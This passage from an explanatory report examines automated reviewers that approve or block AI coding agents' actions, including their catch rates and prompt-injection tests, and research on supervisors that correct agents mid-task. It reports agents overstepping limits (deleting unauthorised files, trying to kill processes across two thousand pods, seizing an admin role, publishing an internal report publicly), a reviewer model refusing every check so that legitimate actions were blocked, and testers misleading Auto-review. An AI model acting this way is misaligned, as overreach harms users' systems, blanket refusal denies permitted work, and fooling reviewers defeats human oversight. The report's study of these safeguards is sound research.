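This is largely excusable, because 132 of the 143 overreaching actions broke a rule that appeared only in the benchmark's answer key, not in the request or anything else the agent had read. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention who owned them. A stranger reading the conversation could not have known about this limit, but the person who wrote the request would have.

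Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a named user and project. They gave the reviewers the same recorded actions again:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions approved, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| The same, with limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
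| Authorised actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| The same, with limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The starting rates differ slightly from those above because the reviewers judged the actions again, and their verdicts vary from run to run. Both kinds of error fell together, which changing a reviewer's strictness cannot achieve. Using a stronger model did not achieve this either. For Codex and Qwen Code, it did not reduce misses at all. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 reasoned checks, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, mistaken blocks rose from 23 to 134.

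Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When all three products ran the 128 tasks again with the extra sentence, no agent proposed an overreaching action. So the programmer could probably prevent most overreach by writing "clean up old branches, only on my laptop and only ones I created". However, the sentences in the experiment covered every limit because they came from the answer key. A real user may forget a limit, or not think of it until the agent has crossed it.

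The agent could also ask the user, but Anthropic says that auto mode nudges it to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions unless the user's prompt or instructions call for them. This makes sense for long unattended runs, though it removes an obvious way to get the information the reviewer most often lacks.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's Auto-review relies more on the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review. The other 720 needed to cross its boundary, and in manual mode each would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

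The number of interruptions therefore falls from 720 to 3. OpenAI says the reduction is usually about 200-fold, and that the ratios depend on the work and how the user has set up the sandbox. The snapshot shows how much less often users are interrupted, but not how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful or whether all seven denials were justified.

To measure safety, Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on synthetic cases, because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions. It denied 90.3% of overreaching actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3% of actions resulting from prompt injection in three categories, but only 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. OpenAI's researchers reviewed those extra misses and often agreed that the action wasn't serious enough to deny.

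OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Auto-review can approve an action if the risk is low, or if the risk is high but the user's authorisation is strong enough. This leaves a gap for medium-risk actions. In one of their runs with stated limits, Yang and colleagues found 76 overreaching actions that Auto-review itself had rated as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. That might satisfy a security team, but probably not a user who had written "only my files".

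If Auto-review has recently denied an action, the user can approve a single retry of exactly the same action, according to OpenAI. The reviewer takes that approval into account when it checks the retry, but it can still refuse if the policy doesn't let the user authorize that kind of action.

Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, compared with about 1% for Codex. The two products send different actions to review, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean Cursor's reviewer is stricter. Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. They also ran the same test cases repeatedly, and the reviewer approved some cases six times and blocked them four times. They took this as a sign that the instructions were unclear and tightened the wording. A published catch rate averages over these inconsistent verdicts, so it doesn't show that a user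 could get either one for the same action.

### Why the published catch rates cannot be ranked

The companies' headline catch rates lie close together, and it is tempting to read them as a score:

| Catch rate | Reviewer | Harmful actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach at Anthropic |
| 89% | Claude Code, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers |
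| 90% | Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic overreach written for Trębacz and colleagues' tests |
| 93% | Claude Code, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by an outside testing company |

The tests differ mainly in difficulty. In the 52 real cases, an agent was trying to help and did something that looked like reasonable problem-solving, so the reviewer had to work out what the user had permitted. The commands in the experiment with testers were obviously dangerous. Whoever writes synthetic cases decides how subtle they are, and the cases in the 90% and 93% tests differ in subtlety. The two reviewers also read different material. If both companies ran their reviewers on each other's cases, their ranking could easily reverse.

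The 93% comes from a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mostly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, and Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had studied the attacks in one set, so the 7% makes the reviewer look somewhat better than it is, and Anthropic warns against applying the figure to real traffic.

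Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude and Codex on the same 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

However, the difference between the products came mostly from the agents, so the test doesn't show which reviewer is better. With no reviewer, attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time, which left almost nothing for auto mode to stop. Without Auto-review, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time, so OpenAI's reviewer prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic also paid for the test, and acknowledges that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review that might do better.

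### Evidence from ordinary use

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closer to measuring what users care about. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other level the company tested.

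Users chose the mode themselves instead of being assigned one at random. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so differences in flagging alone could produce the gap. If each mode had six seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in automatic mode. Automatic sessions might be flagged more often because a block attracts attention even when nothing is wrong. There is no sign that this happened, but Anthropic's article doesn't give the counts needed to rule it out.

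Anthropic also describes three incidents that auto mode prevented inside the company. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another, in a long session, tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small units of computing on a shared cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. A third was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Each agent then found a safer way or checked with the user.

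These stories show that the dangers are real and that the reviewer can detect when an action doesn't match the request. They can't show how often it does so, because a company is much less likely to publish the incidents that its reviewer allowed.

Counting denials doesn't show whether the reviewer blocks the right actions either. The payroll software company Gusto found an auto mode denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, presents this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions under review has about a 10% chance of at least one denial, so false alarms alone could account for Gusto's figure.

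### The new default and its stated limits

Auto mode was optional when it appeared in March 2026. On August 14, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, for users who hadn't chosen another mode. Version 2.1.283 extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) already described that change on September 28. In late October, Anthropic began extending the default to most of its other apps. Scripted runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Cursor has also made its reviewer the default for new users.

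Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises that its reviewer is safe. Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

Trębacz and colleagues report that both human and automated testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They also say it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could word a harmful request to look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for such models, including reading the agent's written reasoning.

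Some customers limit what they let auto mode approve. A cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode when a session involves live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro approves each action himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, so they may be more careful than most. Manual approval also helps only if the person reads the prompts.

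## Does correcting an agent automatically make it more reliable?

The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex are meant to stop harmful actions. Other supervising programs try to help the agent finish its task. When they detect signs that a run is failing, they undo a step, add a warning or suggest what to do next. The correction can rescue a failing run, but it can also cause one that was going well to fail.

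### Rescued runs and broken runs

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, offer a simple way to weigh these two effects. An agent attempts the same N tasks twice, once alone and once with a supervisor that can correct it. The outcomes fall into four groups:

| | Fails with correction | Succeeds with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | A | C (rescued) |
| Succeeds alone | B (broken) | D |

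The agent's failure rate when it works alone, p, is (A + C)/N. The recovery rate, r, is the share of those failures that become successes with correction, C/(A + C). The disruption rate, d, is the share of the agent's successes when working alone that become failures with correction, B/(B + D).

The agent alone succeeds on B + D tasks and the corrected agent on C + D, so correction adds C − B successes. C equals p·r·N, and B equals (1 − p)·d·N. Dividing the difference by N gives:

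change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Correction therefore helps only when p is greater than d/(r + d).

Vasudev and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, ran a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The agent failed 89% of the time. Correction turned 12% of its failures into successes and 56% of its successes into failures. The break-even failure rate was 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so this agent failed often enough to benefit. The expected gain was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points, because the agent had so few successes to lose.

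The 56% is based on very little data. The published percentages fit 150 attempts (three per task), with the agent completing 16 on its own and correction turning nine of those 16 into failures.

The same agent did much better on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. In one round, it answered 58 of 100 questions correctly without correction. Correction fixed 7 of the 42 failures (17%) but turned 11 of the 58 successes (19%) into failures, for a net loss of four. At those rates, correction helps only an agent that fails more than 53% of the time. An agent that succeeded on 90 of 100 tasks would gain about two successes and lose about 17. For correction to break even with such an agent, the supervisor's recovery rate would have to be nine times its disruption rate.

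Some of these rescues and losses are luck, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents twice without any correction, and 12% to 20% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. Luck inflates both r and d but roughly cancels out in the net change, so the net change is more trustworthy.

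### An experiment in which correction mostly did harm

In their full experiment, Vasudev and colleagues tested three models as agents on 100 HotPotQA questions, 202 household tasks, and 30 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on research and tool use. A small language model, called the critic, estimated how likely each run was to fail. When the estimate passed 60%, the supervisor either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (rollback), or let the action stand but told the agent that it might lead to failure (warning). The supervisor could intervene up to three times per task. The researchers tried both versions with the critic's raw estimates and with statistically adjusted ones, for a total of four variants.

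The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. This means that, given one example from a failed run and one from a successful run, it assigned the higher risk to the one from the failed run 94% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

The table gives each agent's success rate alone, followed by its rate with whichever of the four variants did best:

| | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
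|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| Household tasks | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Correction changed the agents' scores by anywhere from a loss of 30 points to a gain of 2.8. Picking the best variant afterwards makes correction look somewhat better than it was. Agents gained only on the household tasks, where they failed at least 83% of the time on their own. The researchers treat the 2.8-point gain as a sign of the effect's direction more than a precise estimate of its size.

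The paper's pooled counts of rescued and broken runs don't match these results. For Qwen and GLM, the counts show more rescued than broken runs across HotPotQA and GAIA, although neither model's success rate improved on either benchmark. The success rates are probably more reliable than the counts.

### Why predicting failure was not enough

A perfect critic would intervene only in runs that were going to fail, so it would not spoil any successful runs and the gain would be p·r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that gain on HotPotQA at 4 to 8 points. Given how often the agents failed, this means rollback rescued only about one failure in six for Qwen and GLM and one in nine for MiniMax. Running the agent twice and always keeping the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points, though that requires a perfect judge of finished answers.

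The losses came from runs that the agent would have completed correctly on its own in the first step or two. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, and the agent had the correct answer immediately. The critic flagged the answer, so the agent began searching. The critic then flagged the search, and the agent ran out of steps without submitting an answer. For MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, which accounts for much of its collapse.

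Leaving the first few steps uncorrected reduced Qwen's losses on HotPotQA but also eliminated its gains on the household tasks.

The warnings also didn't identify the mistake, because the critic had learned from examples labelled only by whether the whole run succeeded, not by which step went wrong. Vasudev and colleagues then had the agent's own model write a specific explanation. Qwen's success rate with warnings rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved alone, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

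However, useful information can make a large difference. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tests warnings in workflows where tools fail without reporting an error. In *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, a review of 348 studies, Zhang and Chang (2026) report that the complete system raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. Issuing the same number of warnings at other moments made no detectable difference. The measurable benefit came from the recovery information in the warnings, such as the names of substitute tools.

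The critic may also have been less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. In the round where Qwen alone answered 58 of 100 questions correctly, the supervisor intervened at least three times on 78 of the 100, including at least 36 that Qwen could answer alone. Some of the later interventions were probably reactions to confusion that the first one caused. Interventions at random moments, at the same overall rate, did almost as well as the critic's, with 49% success against 51%.

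A high AUROC can also come from recognising hard tasks. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 runs by coding agents, including many attempts at the same tasks. Their predictors could partly distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. But given the first 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, the predictors did no better than chance at telling which was which. Such a predictor can therefore help a supervisor identify difficult tasks, but not the attempts that need help.

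Correctly predicting that an agent will fail does not show whether intervening would help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed runs of household tasks up to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting from there. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases, and quitting was best in 48% because the task could no longer be completed. The risk score could not distinguish the cases where an expert would help from those where quitting was better.

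Zhang and colleagues then trained a controller on the results of the interventions. On 300 new tasks, it handed over to the expert, GPT-5.4, in 35% of runs, and the agents succeeded in 45%. A controller that relied on predicted failure handed over in 48%, and the agents succeeded in 37%. The first controller's advantage was small on two sets of reasoning problems.

Vasudev and colleagues showed that two crude forms of correction usually lowered the success rates of three particular agents on two of the three benchmarks. Zhang and Chang caution that such findings don't show that accurate monitoring is harmful in general. The agents tested were far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. A stronger agent fails less often, so correction has fewer failures to prevent, but the agent may also be better at ignoring a mistaken warning.

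### Wink, Meta's test on working engineers

Meta tried a gentler form of correction on its own engineers' coding agents. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) first used a language model to classify about 43,000 runs from five weeks of ordinary work. It found problems in 29% of them, sometimes more than one per run. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16% of runs, kept making faulty tool calls in 14%, made changes nobody had requested in 7%, and got stuck in a loop in 5%.

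The Wink system regularly sends a record of the agent's work so far to a second model, which checks it while the agent keeps working. If the model finds a problem, Wink adds guidance to what the agent reads next. The engineer doesn't see this guidance. For example, an agent was supposed to use a particular code-review tool but began reading the code directly. Wink added an instruction to call the tool, and the agent followed it.

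Meta split its live traffic in half for 15 days and turned Wink on for one half. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session in that half, and the agents used 5.3% fewer tokens. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Sessions were also 4.3% shorter, but that difference could be due to chance.

These effects are small, but they are averages over all sessions, most of which had no detected problem, so the effect on sessions with problems was presumably larger. The main gap is that Meta didn't report whether the finished code was any better. Engineers might intervene less because the agent is doing better work, or because its mistakes are harder to notice.

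Nanda and colleagues also report that agents recovered from 90% of the problems for which Wink intervened once. A language model judged recovery by checking whether the problem came back within the next 15 steps and whether the agent made clear progress, so an agent could count as recovered and still fail the task.

More importantly, the 90% has no comparison group. Agents often correct their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (He, Zhang and Li, 2026) reports 725 cases of this, and Meta's engineers noticed that some agents had recovered before Wink's guidance arrived. The 90% also leaves out runs with more than one intervention, where trouble was most likely to persist or return. Their recovery rate was 79%, and the rate for both groups together was 85%.

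A separate Meta test shows how much a comparison group matters. Wink looked for problems in two random samples of sessions but gave guidance in only one. It found a problem in 18.6% of its checks without guidance and 15.1% with guidance. Guidance therefore reduced problems by roughly a fifth, a worthwhile improvement but much less than a reader would expect from "90% recovery".

### Corrections that break fewer runs

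SWE-PRM, an earlier system for coding agents that Gandhi and colleagues described in 2025, has a second model read the agent's recent work every five steps. The second model gives the agent feedback on inefficiencies such as redundant exploration, loops and failure to stop. Liu and colleagues had no runnable version of SWE-PRM, so they built a close equivalent and compared it with their own system, LivePlan. Both systems supervised agents fixing real software bugs.

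LivePlan uses fixed rules to detect problems and a second model to give advice. The rules check for ten warning signs, such as repeating an action, spending seven steps in a row on the same phase of the work, or submitting a fix without testing it. LivePlan calls the second model only when a rule detects one of these signs, at most once every five steps, and requests advice only on the next step. It blocks the agent's action for the most serious signs and otherwise lets it proceed with the advice attached.

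On the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a difficult set of bugs, advice every five steps raised the three agents' success rates by 2 to 13 points, while LivePlan raised them by 5 to 15. LivePlan also helped an agent that usually succeeded, raising MiniMax-M2.5's success rate from 74.2% to 79.2% on an easier set, SWE-bench Verified.

It is possible to estimate r and d from the numbers of rescued and broken runs that Liu and colleagues report, and compare them with those of Vasudev and colleagues:

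| Correction and agent | Fails alone | Failures rescued | Successes broken | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback, Qwen-3-8B, household pilot | 89% | 12% | 56% | 82% |
| Rollback, Qwen-3-8B, HotPotQA | 42% | 17% | 19% | 53% |
| Advice every five steps, MiniMax-M2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 48% | 18% | 12% | 41% |
| LivePlan, MiniMax-M2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 48% | 17% | 5% | 23% |
| LivePlan, MiniMax-M2.5, SWE-bench Verified | 26% | 22% | 2% | 8% |

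Whether correction helps or harms depends mostly on the disruption rate, which ranges from 2% to 56%, while the recovery rate stays between 12% and 22%. On SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan rescued about as many of MiniMax's runs as the regular advice did (21 against 22) but broke only 7, compared with 17.

The regular advice sometimes made runs fail because the second model had to comment even when nothing was wrong. In one failed run, the agent had just found the faulty code, but the second model concluded that it hadn't and told the agent to keep exploring. Five steps later the second model suggested a fix, but the agent had already decided to give up.

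Liu and colleagues were testing their own system, and their exact disruption rates need some caution. LivePlan turned only two of DeepSeek-V3's successes on SWE-bench Pro into failures, but two uncorrected runs of that agent had different outcomes on 16% of the tasks, so chance alone would probably have produced more than two such failures. The evidence for an overall benefit is stronger, because LivePlan still gained 3 to 10 points when the researchers kept only tasks with the same outcome in both uncorrected runs.

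The advising models were also stronger than the agents, so part of the gain came from their greater programming skill. When fixed messages replaced the advisers, the gains on SWE-bench Pro were only 2 to 6 points. This range is probably a better estimate of how much a supervisor could help the strongest available agent, which has no stronger model to advise it.

### Saving tokens and repairing failed runs

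SupervisorAgent, which Lin and colleagues built to supervise teams of agents, mainly saves money. On GAIA, it cut token use by 30%, even counting its own tokens, while the success rate stayed at 50.9%. On other tests, the success rate changed slightly, for example rising from 92.1% to 92.7% on one set of programming problems and falling from 85.7% to 84.4% on another.

About half of the savings on GAIA came from shortening long tool results, which Lin and colleagues found sometimes removed details the agents needed. When they turned off error correction, the success rate on GAIA fell to 47.9%, so the corrections may have offset some of the harm from shortening. The supervisor made the agents cheaper to run without making them noticeably more reliable, though a company with a large computing bill could reasonably call that a success.

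*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids the danger of breaking good runs because it steps in only after a run has failed. It traces the failure to the decision that probably caused it and gives the agent guidance for another attempt, during which it can also correct the agent. In simulated customer service for shops, airlines and banks, Qwen3.7-max initially failed 123 of 261 tasks. AgentTether repaired 69% of those failures within three more attempts.

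Retrying up to three times without guidance repaired 43%, so AgentTether itself added about 26 percentage points. Wink's recovery figure has no such comparison.

Most of that contribution came from the guidance before each new attempt, which brought the repair rate to 60%. Mid-task correction added the other 9 points. It helped most in banking, where tasks were long and agents gradually stopped following the guidance. There, it repaired 13 tasks that guidance alone had not, but failed on 3 that guidance alone had repaired. AgentTether intervened about 11 times per task in the 13 it repaired and 29 times in the 3 it failed. Zhao and colleagues think that repeated warnings around a necessary action can make an agent keep changing its plan instead of carrying out the action. With GPT-5.4 as the banking agent, mid-task correction added only 5 points.

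The weakness of this approach is that it requires a way to detect that the run failed. In the experiment, the benchmark's evaluator did this. A bank whose agent charges the wrong account may not find out until a customer complains, and the charge may be hard to undo by then.

### Starting again

A supervisor can also abandon a run midway and start a new one. Srinivasan and colleagues simulated this with their recorded coding runs, under a fixed limit on total tokens. In 216 of the 224 combinations of limit and stopping rule they tried, letting the agent continue solved more tasks than restarting, at lower average cost. A restart discards everything the agent has learned about the code and leaves fewer tokens for the new attempt.

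Restarting is more attractive when some of the earlier work is kept. The system in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) saves the agent's edits, which the agent can use or ignore in its new attempt. According to Zhang and Chang, this system raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing raised it only to 66.8%. However, each restart had a fresh budget, unlike the simulated restarts.

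The timing of a restart matters too, and even very strong models choose it badly. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses repeated trial runs to find the points where starting over is more likely to succeed than continuing. Restarting at those points raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting where GPT-6 Astra located the failure lowered it to 37%. In failing runs, the AI judges tended to restart too late or not at all, and the newest ones also restarted most of the successful runs included as decoys. A supervisor has to rely on this kind of judgement during a real task, because it can't rerun the task many times to find out when to restart.

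## When should a supervisor wait for the agent to correct itself?

Agents would have fixed some of the errors that supervisors step in to correct. An agent that clicks the wrong box often notices on the next screen and clicks the right one. A supervisor that waits for this self-recovery avoids needless interference but lets the error stand for longer.

### How often agents recover, and how fast

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReInBench, a dataset built to measure whether agents correct their own errors. It contains 1,259 recorded runs by agents that browse websites, edit documents and spreadsheets, and work across several programs. The agents made 1,403 errors in these runs and corrected 725 of them (52%) unaided. In one run, an agent searching for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It realised the mistake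 one step later and had reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

The median recovery took two steps for agents that operated a computer by mouse and keyboard, and three for a separate set of web tasks. Agents typically noticed an error about one step after making it, but the time they took to fix it varied more. A few recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps.

The models differed a lot. The last column follows from the published counts:

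| Agent's model | Runs | Errors | Corrected unaided | Uncorrected errors per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 46% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 66% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 61% | 31 |
| GPT-5 (web tasks) | 273 | 201 | 33% | 49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as its predecessor and corrected a larger share of them, so it left a supervisor a third as many to fix. It still corrected a larger share on tasks where all three computer-use agents made errors. The 33% for GPT-5 isn't comparable, because that agent worked through different software and its records lack screenshots, which makes a recovery harder to confirm. All four models date from 2025 or early 2026. Current agents probably leave fewer errors uncorrected, though the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

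Two language models separately marked where each error began, where the agent showed that it had noticed, and where the record confirmed that the problem was gone. Three researchers then checked every label, and reread the whole run together when the models disagreed. They could see the models' labels as they worked, which may have swayed them. In 172 of the 725 cases, the agent recovered without acknowledging the error, simply by carrying on until the problem was gone.

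An agent can also correct an error and still fail the task. Among the 727 runs with errors, agents completed 60% of the tasks when they had corrected every error, 18% when they had corrected some, and 21% when they had corrected none. Easy tasks probably account for part of that difference, but one uncorrected error often seems to be enough to make a run fail.

### Whether one recovery helps with the next

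Duan and colleagues also measured how often an agent that had recovered from one error recovered from a later one. The rate was 76% when the second error was of the same type and 47.5% when it was of a different type, which is slightly below the 52% for all errors.

An agent that has fixed an error may fix the same type again by reusing what worked the first time. But some types of error are easier to fix, and an agent would probably fix those repeatedly without having learned anything. Counting pairs of errors also gives extra weight to agents that keep repeating themselves. An agent that makes and fixes the same error five times contributes ten pairs, because each later error is paired with every earlier one. So a supervisor has some reason to be patient with an error that the agent has already fixed in the same run, but a past recovery is a poor reason to trust the agent with a new kind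 of problem.

### Predicting recovery at the moment of error

A supervisor would like to know in advance which errors the agent will fix. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict this. It uses the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. The steps include the agent's written reasoning, actions, results and any screenshots.

ReCoF has several small statistical models trained on earlier errors and their outcomes. Each uses the text, the images or both to estimate how likely the error is to persist. A language model separately reads the same steps and gives a yes-or-no prediction of whether the agent will recover. In simplified form, ReCoF gives each estimate a weight of *w* + *r* if the language model predicts that the error will persist and *w* − *r* if it predicts a recovery. ReCoF learns both numbers from past cases. It also accounts for which model is running the agent,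 since some recover more often than others.

The researchers scored the predictions with macro-F1, which gives the two outcomes equal weight and, for each, counts both missed cases and false alarms. ReCoF scored 73% to 74% for the three computer-use agents. It beat the best alternative by 7%, 2% and 18% in relative terms, an average of 9%. The best alternative was asking a language model for the prediction, although another method tied with it for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 18% gain was for Kimi, whose test set had only 18 uncorrected errors, of which ReCoF identified about 11 and the language model alone 8.

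ReCoF was right about 74% to 77% of the time. Judging by the published scores, a supervisor that always expected a recovery would have been right 56% to 67% of the time. ReCoF is therefore useful, but it missed between a quarter and two fifths of the errors that the agents never fixed.

Duan and colleagues tested ReCoF's predictions on recorded runs without using them to intervene, so the experiment doesn't show that acting on them would help agents complete more tasks. The researchers also gave ReCoF the step that contained the error, which a supervisor in actual use would have to identify first.

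### Experiments that did intervene

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) came closer to directly testing the decision to intervene in *Sentry*. Sentry is a supervisor that checks for loops, stalled progress and unsupported reasoning, and gives the agent advice drawn from earlier recoveries. The researchers took 200 moments when Sentry was set to intervene and continued each run twice, once with its advice and once without.

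Agents recovered from 33.5% of the problems unaided and 60.5% with advice. The supervisor chose its moments with some care, but across 200 cases its advice improved the final score in 74, made no difference in 101 and lowered it in 25. Without the check on whether help was needed, the agent's average reward on a simulated shopping site fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 it earned with no supervisor. The agent ran on a small model, so a stronger one would probably have recovered unaided more often.

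A supervisor can wait briefly without losing the benefit of intervening. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent doing simulated household tasks an outdated description of its surroundings, then made it look again after various delays. They used 93 tasks that the agent could complete when nothing went wrong. Looking again immediately produced a net gain of 7 successes, and looking again one action later produced a net gain of 11. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the delay hurt. When the description was accurate, making the agent look again immediately turned 6 of the 93 successes into failures.

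Xiao and colleagues then built a controller that considers stepping in only at one, two and four actions after a possible error. It estimates the chance of success with and without a second look, and steps in only if the estimates favour doing so. On 300 new runs, it raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, turning 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. It did not step in on any run with correct information.

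Waiting also needs a limit, because some agents take dozens of steps to recover and others never do. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, describe the danger on both sides: stepping in early cuts off useful exploration, and stepping in late lets errors compound. In their system, a reviewing model that decides to let the agent continue also rates how urgent the next review is, from 0 to 1. The next review comes after

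shortest interval + (1 − urgency) × (longest interval − shortest interval)

steps. With limits of 4 and 20 steps, for example, an urgency of 0.75 means another look after 8 steps. The agent can also request a rollback, which brings the review forward but doesn't undo anything unless the reviewer agrees.

### How people and models choose their moment

Language models seem to intervene too soon when they supervise. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), Teo, Jain and colleagues compared 50 people with four models as teachers watching a student try to solve 30 brain teasers. The student was a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, so every teacher could watch the same recorded attempts. The transcript appeared 50 characters at a time, and the teacher, who had the solution, could interrupt once.

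| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened | 74% | 94% |
| Average point of intervention | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Intervened when the student would have failed | 83% | over 99% |
| Intervened when the student would have succeeded | 37% | 72% |
| The same, with full information | 40% | 0% |

The student failed 24 of the 30 puzzles on its own, so a perfect supervisor would have stepped in 80% of the time. The models' 94% is not far above that. Their weakness was that they interrupted almost regardless of how the attempt was going. People waited longer and discriminated better, but they also let more failures pass. (The third row follows from the published counts. The rows about successful attempts rest on only six puzzles, and for people that means 30 attempts in each condition.)

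When the models were given the whole transcript, the student's final answer and a verdict on whether that answer was correct, they stopped interrupting students who would have succeeded. The verdict alone could explain this change, and nobody supervising a live agent has it. People who received the same verdict still intervened in 12 of 30 successful attempts. Four of those interventions praised or confirmed the answer, and others pointed out a faulty step. Such comments are reasonable from a teacher but would distract an agent that is about to finish.

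In tests on debugging problems, two simple changes failed to stop GPT-5.2 from intervening too early. It stepped in after the first piece of transcript whether the pieces were 50 or 300 characters long, and telling it to intervene only if truly necessary made almost no difference. The problem varies by model. On mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 interrupted 95% of the attempts that would have succeeded, while Gemini 3 Flash interrupted only 13%.

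Across all 1,500 problems, 25.5% of the models' interventions without the verdict turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4% did the reverse. Those models could see the solution. A supervisor without it would probably correct fewer wrong answers and change more right answers to wrong ones.

People also differ in when they step in. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people using a web agent on 400 tasks and sorted them into four groups. The first group almost never stepped in, and the second stepped in often and traded control back and forth with the agent. The third made brief, early corrections and handed control back, while the fourth stepped in late and finished the job themselves. Because the study had only 20 participants, a study of other people might not find exactly the same groups.

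The participants intervened to fix errors, to state preferences they had left out, and sometimes to stop the agent before a mistake they couldn't undo. Models were poor at predicting these interventions. The published scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 16 of the 37 steps where people intervened and raised 59 false alarms.

### What waiting costs

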